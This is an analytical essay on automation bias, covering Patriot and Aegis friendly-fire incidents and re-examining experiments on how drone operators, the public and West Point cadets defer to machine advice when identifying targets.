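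It is not obvious that the crew showed automation bias. They made a commission error, but they checked the classification before firing. The check failed because the Tornado couldn't answer, and the battery had little other evidence. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Most of the excessive trust came from the organisation that wrote the rules and designed the training.

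#### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired at anything. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, Patriot again needed an operator's consent to fire, whereas automatic mode alone had only let operators veto a launch.

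On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

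The officer had consented to the launch without realising it. He may not yet have decided whether the track was real when the system launched by default. A log would show an order followed by a launch, exactly as it would if he had agreed with the machine.

The official findings on this incident are much less detailed. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than twenty months to release them. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not say how. In Hawley's account, by contrast, the crews probably never singled out the jet and were shooting at a missile that did not exist. Hawley had unusual access to the people involved, but he was defending a warning he had given eleven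 years earlier.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley attributes the recommendation to hindsight bias. The board knew that the target was a friendly jet, while the officer had only a few moments to doubt a screen that showed an incoming missile.

#### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three broad weaknesses behind the Patriot incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

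Hawley agrees that operators should question the system, but doubts that they can do so reliably. The general who asked for the laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A person who has watched an uneventful screen all day must suddenly work out what is happening and know the software well enough to tell when it is wrong. Hawley would keep automatic firing, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He wants crews to have longer training that includes difficult cases, and to learn when to trust the system.

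The Army made some of these changes. It added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley it did not lengthen training much, and crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the test script. The Air Force, meanwhile, took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval. This changed the default again, so that units do not fire unless approval arrives in time. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for it.

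### Army and Navy practice

The CSET report compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems can do nearly the same things, but the Army and Navy have used them differently. The table below shows how Kahn and colleagues match the two systems' settings. The last column is inferred from their descriptions.

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the operator | Manual | Manual | No launch |
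| Labels aircraft and missiles | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification | No launch |
| Picks out threats for an operator to engage | Auto SM | Semi-automatic | No launch |
| Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Auto-Special | Automatic | Launch |

The Army had what the report calls a "bias towards the system". Its 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default, and its training was mostly rote drills. Kahn and colleagues note that crews in some of the 2003 incidents confirmed wrong targets in semi-automatic mode, so they evidently kept trusting the software even in the setting that required their consent. The Navy, by contrast, had a "bias towards the human". Several sailors helped identify each contact, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment could fail.

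That manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. It also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct identification signal did not come. A service can teach its people to be wary of equipment and still give them a default rule that leads them to shoot at a friendly aircraft with a faulty transmitter. Something close to this happened to the Tornado, although the Army's approach was supposedly the opposite.

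The comparison shows that the same technology allows very different divisions of work, but it is weak evidence of their effects. The Navy's error in 1988 and the Army's two in 2003 involved different missions, threats and equipment, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach removes the risk.

They make three recommendations, drawing also on cases about Tesla drivers and about Airbus and Boeing cockpits:

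- Organisations should set and maintain standards for what users must understand about a system.
- Designers should follow a consistent philosophy that takes account of human limits, and explain any departure from it to existing users.
- Organisations should review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

The air-defence cases support all three, with some qualifications. Standards help only if they cover the right things. The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on false alarms. On the *Vincennes*, all but one of the officers in the air-defence team were qualified for their positions. The ship's displays had problems that consistency would not have fixed: one device silently stopped following the aircraft, and the main screens left out altitude. Fogarty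 recommended changes to both.

The F/A-18 shootdown most complicates the third recommendation. Commanders quickly revised their policy after the Tornado shootdown, but the revision gave the word "ready" a new and lethal meaning that the officer who used it seems not to have had in mind. A new rule of this kind needs to be rehearsed with the crews who will use it, including with a false track, before anyone relies on it.

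### Why incidents can't give rates

Patriot's combat record does not clearly show how often crews wrongly defer to a machine, because the rate of mistaken shootdowns depends on whether they are counted per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriot units fired at nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. That is roughly one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties, or two in eleven Patriot engagements (18%).

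The rate at which crews followed wrong advice is also unknown, because nobody has published a count of the false missile tracks that appeared on their screens. If there were only the two that led to shootdowns, crews followed the wrong advice every time. If there were forty, they followed it 5% of the time, and otherwise refused it or waited until the track disappeared. Something like the second case seems more likely, since The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit whose operators saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were real.

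Correct refusals tend to go unrecorded because nothing happens afterwards. On the morning of the *Vincennes* shootdown, the frigate USS *Sides* was about eighteen miles away and tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, gave off no fighter signals and behaved as earlier flights had, so he turned his attention elsewhere. His judgement is on the public record only because the *Vincennes* fired. It is not a clean comparison with Rogers's, since the *Sides* was not in a gunfight. Correct deference is also poorly recorded. The Defense Science Board's summary gives the number of successful engagements, nine, but not what each crew thought or how long it took.

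Investigators who start from a disaster also have many possible causes to choose from. The British inquiry named eight groups of contributory factors for the Tornado, and the minister who presented it to Parliament, Caplin (2004), said "no single cause was to blame". American officials stressed the aircraft's faulty identification equipment, while Hawley stressed training. Each is probably right that correcting the problem they stressed might have prevented the shot. But this doesn't show which factor matters most in general, because the broad criteria and hurried training were also present on all the days when nothing went wrong.

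The explanation of the *Vincennes* shootdown changed several times. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The investigation contradicted him on each point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that people had suspected Aegis until leaked findings shifted the blame to its operators. Decades later, the CSET report used the case as an example of people failing to trust a machine.

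The outcome of an incident affects later policy as well as how people explain the incident. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*. The rules were then revised to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty lists the memory of the *Stark* among the pressures on Rogers. If Flight 655 had been an F-14 on an attack run, people would probably have said that Rogers had learned from the *Stark*, even though he would have made the same decision on the same poor information.

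## Random machine advice on whether to fire

Experiments can show how often people give up a correct judgement because a machine contradicts it, which accident records can't. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone, in which a robot gave participants random advice on each target.

### Twelve targets and a robot

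The first experiment had 135 participants, all undergraduates. Each visited twelve places with the drone, which flew itself. At each place, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemy and four as civilian ally. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried.

On each trial, the participant first identified the target as an enemy or an ally and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant identified the target and rated their confidence again. After another comment from the robot, the participant fired a missile or withdrew. The robot disagreed on half the trials, regardless of who was right. Nobody told participants that its advice was random or whether their own answers had been correct.

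The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they began by showing them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were the participant's.

The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people in the United States.

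| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept it after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, half of the students sat near a life-size humanoid and the other half saw it projected on a screen, and there was no detectable difference in how often the two groups reversed their identifications. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine with no human features did, and 65.1% when the same machine only displayed its answer in a text box. The text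 box, which is the most similar to an ordinary decision-support system, was nearly as influential as the humanoid.

In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse an initial judgement of "ally" than one of "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

### Disagreement and confidence

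Students in the first experiment started with an average confidence of 55. When they kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points if the robot agreed and fell by about 9.5 points if it disagreed. The robot answered at random, so its agreement was not evidence that they were right.

Participants who kept their initial answer had been more confident in it (66 on average) than those who switched to the robot's (49). Switching did not raise confidence, which averaged 48 afterwards, so these participants seem to have adopted the robot's answer without being convinced by it. The online participants behaved similarly, except that their confidence rose slightly after switching, from 50 to 54.

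In four experiments with written scenarios about physical education, *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (2026) found that people whose judgement conflicted with an AI's advice trusted the AI less and felt less able to make good decisions with it. The scenarios had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the loss of trust was justified.

In the drone task, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their choices more often and gained more confidence when it agreed with them. The average rating was about 4 out of 5. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people gave way at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just out of politeness or obedience. But the ratings came after the task, so some people may have rated the robot highly because they had already followed it. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at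 this particular task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they were right 65% of the time and the robot 50%.

### When switching pays

Suppose a person is right with probability p and her adviser with probability q, independently of each other, and there are only two possible answers. They can disagree in two ways. Either she is right and the adviser wrong, with probability p(1−q), or the adviser is right and she is wrong, with probability (1−p)q. Once they have disagreed, the chance that she is the one who is right is

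p(1−q) / [p(1−q) + (1−p)q].

This probability is below one half exactly when q is greater than p. If she cares only about being right, she should switch when the adviser is more accurate than she is, and otherwise keep her answer. An operator who is right 70% of the time and disagrees with software that is right 90% of the time has a 21% chance of being right.

For the first drone experiment, p is 0.721 and q is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.721. The robot's disagreement was no evidence that the students were wrong, and on average they should have kept their answers.

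The rule holds even if the two are not independent. If a blurred image misleads both, they will disagree less often, but when they do disagree, the more accurate one is still more likely to be right. However, p must describe the case at hand. A student who hadn't seen the mark was guessing, so p was 0.5 for that photograph, and on average she lost nothing by taking the robot's guess instead of her own.

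The rule also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is doubtful when the decision is whether to fire. Suppose the operator above thinks a target is civilian and the software identifies it as an enemy. If enemies and civilians are equally common and equally hard to recognise, there is a 79% probability that the target is an enemy. She can reasonably accept the software's identification but should still hold fire if killing a civilian is more than about four times as bad as letting an enemy go.

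### Which answers the students gave up

The students didn't reverse their answers blindly. Let a be the share of initially right answers that they reversed after a disagreement, and b the share of initially wrong ones. The reported reversal rate and final accuracy then give two equations:

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583

0.721(1−a) + 0.279b = 0.538

Subtracting the second from the first gives a ≈ 0.53, and then b ≈ 0.72. The students reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. For every 1,000 disagreements, that means:

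| | First answer right (721) | First answer wrong (279) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 338 | 79 |
| Reversed | 383 | 200 |

The calculation assumes that students' initial answers were as accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed as they were overall. This is reasonable because the robot disagreed regardless of whether the student was right. The calculation also pools all students' answers, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about any one student.

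By these numbers, students' initial answers had been right 81% of the time when they kept them and 66% of the time when they gave them up. They had some sense of which answers were weak, but most of the ones they gave up were correct. Switching answers as they did would have improved their accuracy if the robot had been right more than about 66% of the time. With a robot that was right 90% of the time, the same behavior would have raised their accuracy to about 86%.

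Accuracy fell to 53.8% only in the trials where the robot disagreed with the student. In the other half, the robot agreed and students almost never changed their answers, so accuracy over the whole task fell from 72% to about 63%. The university's press release, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), reports that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50% without mentioning that this covers only the trials with a disagreement.

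The published figures for the second experiment are harder to reconcile. The same calculation gives reversals of 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, but in the paper's statistical model, people reversed less often when they had been right. If they had reversed both kinds equally often, their final accuracy would have been about 45%, higher than the 41.3% the paper reports.

Both findings can be true only if participants' first answers were more than 75% accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. Because the robot disagreed at random, on more than 2,500 trials, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. One of the reported figures may be wrong, or the researchers may have calculated them from different sets of trials. This discrepancy affects the size of the fall in accuracy, but not the reversal rate of 67.3%.

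### Was it overtrust?

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 workshop paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, the chance that its recommendation is faulty, or both. The drone participants meet this definition because they thought the robot was better at the task than they were, when it was actually worse.

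It is less clear that they were unreasonable. They knew that the robot could make mistakes, but not how often, and they received no feedback that would let them find out. The researchers had introduced it as a partner that would help, and in the first experiment its answer matched the student's on the practice trial. It would be ordinary to guess that a research team's image-recognition robot is right more than two times in three, and a student who assumed this was sensible to change an answer based on a shaky memory.

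The students' only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If a person does better than chance and an independent adviser disagrees with her half the time in the long run, the adviser must be guessing. But twelve trials are too few to show this. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student on about a third of trials, but in roughly one session in six it would disagree on at least six of the twelve.

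The participants also had nothing to check the advice against, whereas the students in the 1999 flight experiment had reliable gauges. The marks in the drone task had been visible for less than a second, and participants had only their memory of them to go on. Their reversals are therefore an imperfect example of automation bias.

Some of the group's other research fits the label better, because participants had evidence that the robot was unreliable and could see a better option. The workshop paper cites staged emergencies in which people followed robots away from clearly marked exits, even after seeing the robots make obvious mistakes.

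Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they call for studies of soldiers, police and medics. Participants also had no deadline, unlike in the timed identification task that Kahn and colleagues used in 2026. The photographs passed quickly, but the last one stayed on the screen for as long as a participant wanted. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about people who answer too late, and a rushed operator might defer either more or less.

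The study also had no comparison group that received the same random advice from a person, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that people who are unsure often change their minds when anyone contradicts them.

### Experiments since 2024

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on these objections, though none of them repeats the drone task.

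*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months working with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. They then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war, and their assistant recommended minimising total deaths at the expense of civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human, just under half of each group. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between robots and humans. No cadets went without advice, so some may have changed because they were asked again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the advice made their decisions worse.

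Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do receive feedback. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

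One version of the assistant was right half the time, like Holbrook's robot. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, participants sided with it in 77% of disagreements on the first question and 54% on the fourth. The figure rose to 80% on the last question, which the researchers had chosen because the participant was unsure of it. This suggests that feedback would have reduced deference in the drone task but not removed it, especially when people were unsure. But following the assistant on these last questions did little harm. Across all versions of the assistant, participants were right on 51% of them beforehand and 47% afterwards. The rule for switching predicts a small loss, since people who are right half the time have little to lose by changing their minds.

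In other experiments, people were too reluctant to follow advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 62%, so they should usually have deferred. Instead, they moved their estimates towards the AI's answer by an average of seven percentage points, and their accuracy rose only to 66%.

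Half of Kovach's participants knew how accurate the AI was, but they revised their estimates by amounts similar to those who didn't know. So not knowing an adviser's accuracy doesn't automatically make people defer to it. Participants had a generous 60 seconds for each photograph and, as at Shannon, almost never ran out of time (68 of 60,320 rounds).

Counting reversals can miss some of the advice's influence. When Kovach's participants were at least 90% sure that someone was under 21 and the AI answered "over", their average estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 32%. An average of 32% still favours the original answer, so in the drone task this change would have appeared only as a drop in confidence.

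In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. For Holbrook's students, the figures were 72% and 53%.

The students thus followed far more advice, both right and wrong, than people in the ten datasets, but they were about as good at telling the two apart. Berger and colleagues measure this ability on a scale from signal detection theory, where 0 means no ability. Calculated from the averages, the score is about 0.5 for the students and 0.4 for the ten datasets.

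Whether people could look at the evidence again may explain part of that difference. Kovach's participants could look at the face again before revising their estimate, while the students had only a fading memory. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found that people tended to believe a household healthcare robot over a person's memory when the two conflicted, and that many still did so when they suspected a malfunction. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only whether people could recheck the evidence.

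Experience with AI may also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no prior experience of AI read written explanations of its suggestions. They switched answers 77% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but also 73% of the time when the AI was wrong, so explanations alone did not protect them from bad advice. Participants with some experience switched less often, 51% and 37% of the time respectively.

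Berger and colleagues propose not showing people the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In their ten datasets, this was between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The same formula implies that the accuracy of Holbrook's students would have stayed at 72% even with a random robot, instead of falling to 63%, if they had worked this way with a second student of equal ability settling each disagreement. But a second person would have had to judge half of the targets, and would need to have seen the original photographs. In a real command post, that person would also have to be available and decide before the timeout.

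## Identifying aircraft in seven to ten seconds: the public and West Point cadets

Participants in the drone experiments could take as long as they liked over each target. Two linked studies used a similar task with a time limit, and the second tested future army officers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army.

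### Ten aircraft and an adviser

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. A guide listed three features to look at: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Ten more aircraft followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify each one, with some of its features partly or wholly hidden. After their first answer, they usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", as the adviser was described. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants then saw their first answer again on a new screen and gave a final one. In one of the nine versions of the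 task, they were told that the team could not be reached, and their first answer stood.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so every kind of adviser, including the supposedly well-tested ones, was right about half the time. The advice therefore contradicted participants on about half the trials, however good they were at the task.

Horowitz and Kahn write that participants had ten or seven seconds "to make an identification". This limit applied to the first answer, which was the participants' own judgement. Neither study mentions a limit on the final answer, so participants apparently had no time limit for settling a disagreement with the adviser. An operator with a veto window does have a limit at that stage, because her countdown starts when the recommendation appears.

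Participants also don't seem to have missed turns by being slow. Eight of the nine versions included advice, so about 80,140 of the 90,160 trials in the first study should have included it. The researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers in 80,158 trials. Either everyone answered in time, or the picture disappeared at the time limit and people could still answer. The studies can't show who would have failed to answer before a deadline.

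### Knowing a little about AI

In the first study, participants changed their answers on 23% of the trials with advice. If they changed only answers that the adviser had contradicted, they gave way in about 46% of disagreements. The true figure may be lower, because careless participants may also have changed answers that the adviser had confirmed. Holbrook's participants gave way more often, in 58% and 67% of disagreements.

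Horowitz and Kahn examined which participants were more likely to switch their answers after advice from an AI. They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining two quiz questions about AI, a question about exposure to the subject, and questions about programming and the use of products such as translation software. They then estimated how often people with different scores would switch, holding other characteristics at their averages.

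| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

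The upward part of the curve rests on many people, but the downward part is less secure. For the combined score x, the fitted model changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

1.289x − 1.547x².

This expression is largest at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below roughly 0.31, so most were on the rising side of the fitted curve. The 16% at the far end corresponds to a score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86. At 0.86 the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

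The unadjusted switching rates also fall among people with above-average scores, so the decline isn't purely a product of the formula. But they peak at a score of about 0.2, half the score at which the fitted curve peaks. The data support a modest rise and some kind of fall, but don't clearly show how much a person has to know before the fall begins.

The curve also describes switching, which is not the same as automation bias. Half of the advice was right, so switching includes cases where a participant had misread the tail and took correct advice. Those who knew most may have switched less because they recognised bad advice, or because they resisted all advice.

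Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has better evidence on this point. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, those with little background in AI improved their answer about half the times they changed it after AI advice, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at judging when to switch, at least among those who were poor at the task.

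The proposed explanation is harder to test, because the researchers measured what people knew about AI and not whether they overestimated their knowledge. Later research at Aalto University in Finland casts some doubt on it. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the participants who knew most about AI were the most overconfident. The Aalto team studied people's confidence in their own performance when using ChatGPT, which is different from deferring to an adviser when identifying aircraft. Both results can therefore be right, but knowing about AI evidently doesn't prevent overconfidence in every setting.

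Other factors affected switching about as much as knowledge of AI did. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. Participants were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI in the harder rounds. The description suggests that those rounds combined the seven-second limit with the hidden features. If so, the effect of time pressure cannot be separated from that of the poorer view.

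### Cadets and comparable civilians

For the second study, Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because the harder ones hid a feature completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

| | Civilians (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 52% | 77% |
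| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate of switching to wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Classed as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The two pairs of error rates describe the same mistakes. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the trials analysed. In about half of those trials the advice was right, so it could not have misled anyone. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Dividing the raw counts by half the trials gives 18.0% and 7.8%, so the adjustments changed little. Either way, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

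The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). For civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. These rates are about half the overall rates in the paper's summary tables, which are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

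Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration, meaning that their trust matched what the system deserved. It was reasonable to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. But the tested and untested advisers were equally accurate, and the cadets couldn't have discovered this because they received no feedback on the ten aircraft. The result shows that cadets used the description they were given, but not that they would recognise an unreliable system if its description were good.

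### When agreement counts as rejection

Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, going by the last row of the table. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. This conclusion depends on how they counted rejections.

They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials doesn't fit that description. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the task involved AI advice. The expected number of easier trials with AI advice is therefore

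- 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for civilians, and
- 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for cadets.

The paper reports 1,592 and 516, which are close to these totals. There should be only half as many trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, about 780 and 262.

The paper's classification of outcomes suggests the same. Its figure sorts trials into four boxes, according to whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed it, with "followed" meaning switched to the adviser's answer. There is no separate box for advice that matched the participant's first answer, though such trials did occur. The sample screen in the appendix shows one, in which the analyst and the participant both identified the aircraft as friendly. A participant who sensibly keeps her answer in such a trial has not switched, so if the advice is right, the trial goes in the box for algorithm aversion.

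The counts much more likely include AI advice that agreed with participants than only contradictions from both human and AI advisers, although either method would give totals of about 1,560 and 524. The paper states that this part of the analysis concerns AI advice only. Its statistical model covers 870 trials with wrong advice, which is close to the number expected if agreement was included. About 820 participants had answered enough of the questionnaire to be in the model, and they should have received wrong AI advice on about 910 easier trials, whether or not it contradicted them. If the 870 were instead contradictions by either kind of adviser, participants' first answers would have been right only 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

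This makes the aversion figures almost impossible to interpret. A cadet who is right 77% of the time and switches whenever correct advice contradicts her has no aversion. But half of her trials come with correct advice, and on 77% of those she is already right and has no reason to switch, so the paper's method would class 38.5% of all her trials as algorithm aversion. A cadet who always ignores the advice would score 50%. The measure can therefore only range from 38.5% to 50% for people as accurate as the cadets, and from 26% to 50% for people who are right 52% of the time. Similar scores of 44.4% and 45.1% don't show that the two groups were equally averse.

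Researchers who study reliance on AI usually avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its main measure to these cases because agreement does not clearly show reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise warns that nothing can be inferred about reliance when the person's first answer matches the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes three ways of classifying outcomes. The three differ on many cases, but none treats a correct answer confirmed by correct advice as a failure to rely on the AI.

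A rough correction is possible. Suppose that exactly half of the AI's advice was right, and that people's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers. Of the 258 cadet trials with right advice, about 199 would then be agreements, leaving 59 disagreements. Subtracting the agreements from the 229 supposed rejections leaves 30 real ones, or 51% of the disagreements. The same steps give the other figures:

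| When the AI contradicted the first answer | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 35% | 10% |
| Right advice rejected | 80% | 51% |

On these numbers, the cadets did better in both respects. Kahn and colleagues may therefore have been right when they predicted that cadets would be less averse to algorithms than the public, though they dropped the prediction because the two rates looked the same.

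But the correction depends on its assumptions, and the civilians' figures look odd. Under those assumptions, they would have given up 35% of their right answers after bad advice and only 20% of their wrong answers after good advice, which is worse than switching at random. More likely, they improved after the practice rounds. If 65% of their first answers were right, they followed 28% of the wrong advice and rejected 72% of the right advice. Cadets may have done worse once they had a time limit. If 65% of their first answers were also right, they followed 12% of the wrong advice and rejected 68% of the right advice.

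The cadets' advantage in resisting bad advice holds under all of these assumptions because it depends on switches that the researchers observed. Their advantage in accepting good advice may be large or close to zero. The researchers have every participant's first answer, so they could settle the question by counting only the cases where that answer differed from the advice.

### Did training make the difference?

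Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as a success for training. Horowitz was more careful in the same article, saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' education is probably not typical of the military today. The paper says it cannot prove the cause.

Some evidence suggests that training helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, and they expect to use such systems in combat. They scored much higher than the civilians on background in AI, 0.41 compared with 0.25. However, the study did not assign anyone to training or test cadets before and after it, so other differences between cadets and civilians could also explain the result.

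The most obvious difference is that the cadets could do the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, against 50% expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after each answer. Presumably many of them had not understood the guide or weren't trying very hard. A civilian who was guessing lost nothing on average by switching to the AI's answer, like the students who had missed a mark in the drone task, so calling that automation bias would be misleading. A cadet who had matched the wings and tail to the guide had a good reason not to switch.

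The difference between the groups remains large after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. This adjustment can remove only part of the effect of skill, because five answers are a poor measure of it. Someone who guesses will get at least four of the five right almost one time in five. But skill may not explain the whole difference. In the first study, even people with perfect practice scores switched 18% of the time after AI advice, more than the cadets' overall rate of 14%.

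Research on radiologists also suggests that experience protects people against wrong AI advice in a way that accuracy alone does not. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced groups all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced group fell to 19.8% and the very experienced group to 45.5%, so even the most experienced readers got most of those mammograms wrong.

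If training did help the cadets, it was probably not because they had learned about AI. Within the study, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The curve from the first study doesn't predict the cadets' result either. Its formula gives a switching rate of about 24% or 25% for both the civilians' average score and the cadets', although the comparison is inexact because the second study weighted the parts of the score differently.

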